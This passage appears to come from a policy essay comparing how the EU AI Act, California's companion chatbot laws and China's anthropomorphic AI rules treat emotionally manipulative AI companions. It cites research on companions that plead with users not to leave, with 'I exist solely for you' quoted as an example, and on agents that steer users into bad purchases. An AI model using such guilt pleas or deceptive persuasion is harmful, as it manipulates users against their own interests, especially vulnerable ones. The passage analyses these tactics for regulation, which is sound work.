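De Freitas and colleagues say that farewell tactics fit the Act's language about subliminal manipulation. That seems too quick, because a written plea is not subliminal and 82 extra seconds of conversation are hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case against a companion that had used the same tactics for months on someone who was losing sleep or work as a result. Ordinary comfort is lawful because it needn't distort any decision or do any harm. Trying to evoke an emotion without telling the user is also lawful under Article 5 unless it leads to a harmful decision. The Act's separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, which began to apply in August 2026, does not prohibit emotional pleas.

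California's law started out stricter. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. This requirement would have covered all the farewell tactics. By July 2025, the bill instead targeted strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating users emotionally, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). The Legislature's summary of the September version focuses on disclosure, and the law the governor signed in October has no general ban on emotional manipulation.

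California's companion chatbot law requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have procedures to prevent harmful content, such as material about suicide, and must report to the state every year, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. A companion that discloses it is an AI and then pleads with an adult user not to leave would comply. The law also excludes customer service bots and stand-alone voice assistants, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

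California strengthened its protection of children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The laws signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A time limit could end a conversation that a child was struggling to leave, but operators need not give these protections to adults whose age they have established.

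Article 19 of China's rules requires providers to offer an easy way out, stop promptly when the user asks to leave, and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Answering a request to exit with "I exist solely for you" looks like a clear breach. It is less certain that the article covers a user who types "I'm going to head off now", because a provider could argue that this was part of the conversation and not an instruction to close the service.

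Other articles are broader. Article 8 bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. It also bans pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal to replace social contact or control users' psychology. According to City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must remind all users, not only those who seem dependent, of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The rules also require an agent to respond with calming content when a user shows extreme emotional swings.

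The rules give special protection to minors, who may not have virtual partners or relatives, and to elderly people. A grieving 40-year-old is in neither group. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) call this way of identifying vulnerable people too simple and propose considering users' mental state. They also find some of the rules' central concepts unclear. This matters because the rules ban emotional manipulation, which is hard to define.

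The American and Chinese rules differ partly because they reflect different views of the user. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares New York's and California's laws with a draft of China's rules. In 辛's account, the American laws let adults decide how intimate to be with a machine and intervene mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people.

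An agent like the one that Sabour and colleagues used to recommend bad purchases could escape both China's rules and California's. China's rules exclude customer service and work assistants that don't provide ongoing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to reach providers outside the country. California's law covers only companion agents. Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems of any kind, so if a friendly shopping agent deceived a European buyer into paying for a product that didn't exist, the buyer might have a case, provided the loss was large enough to count as significant harm.
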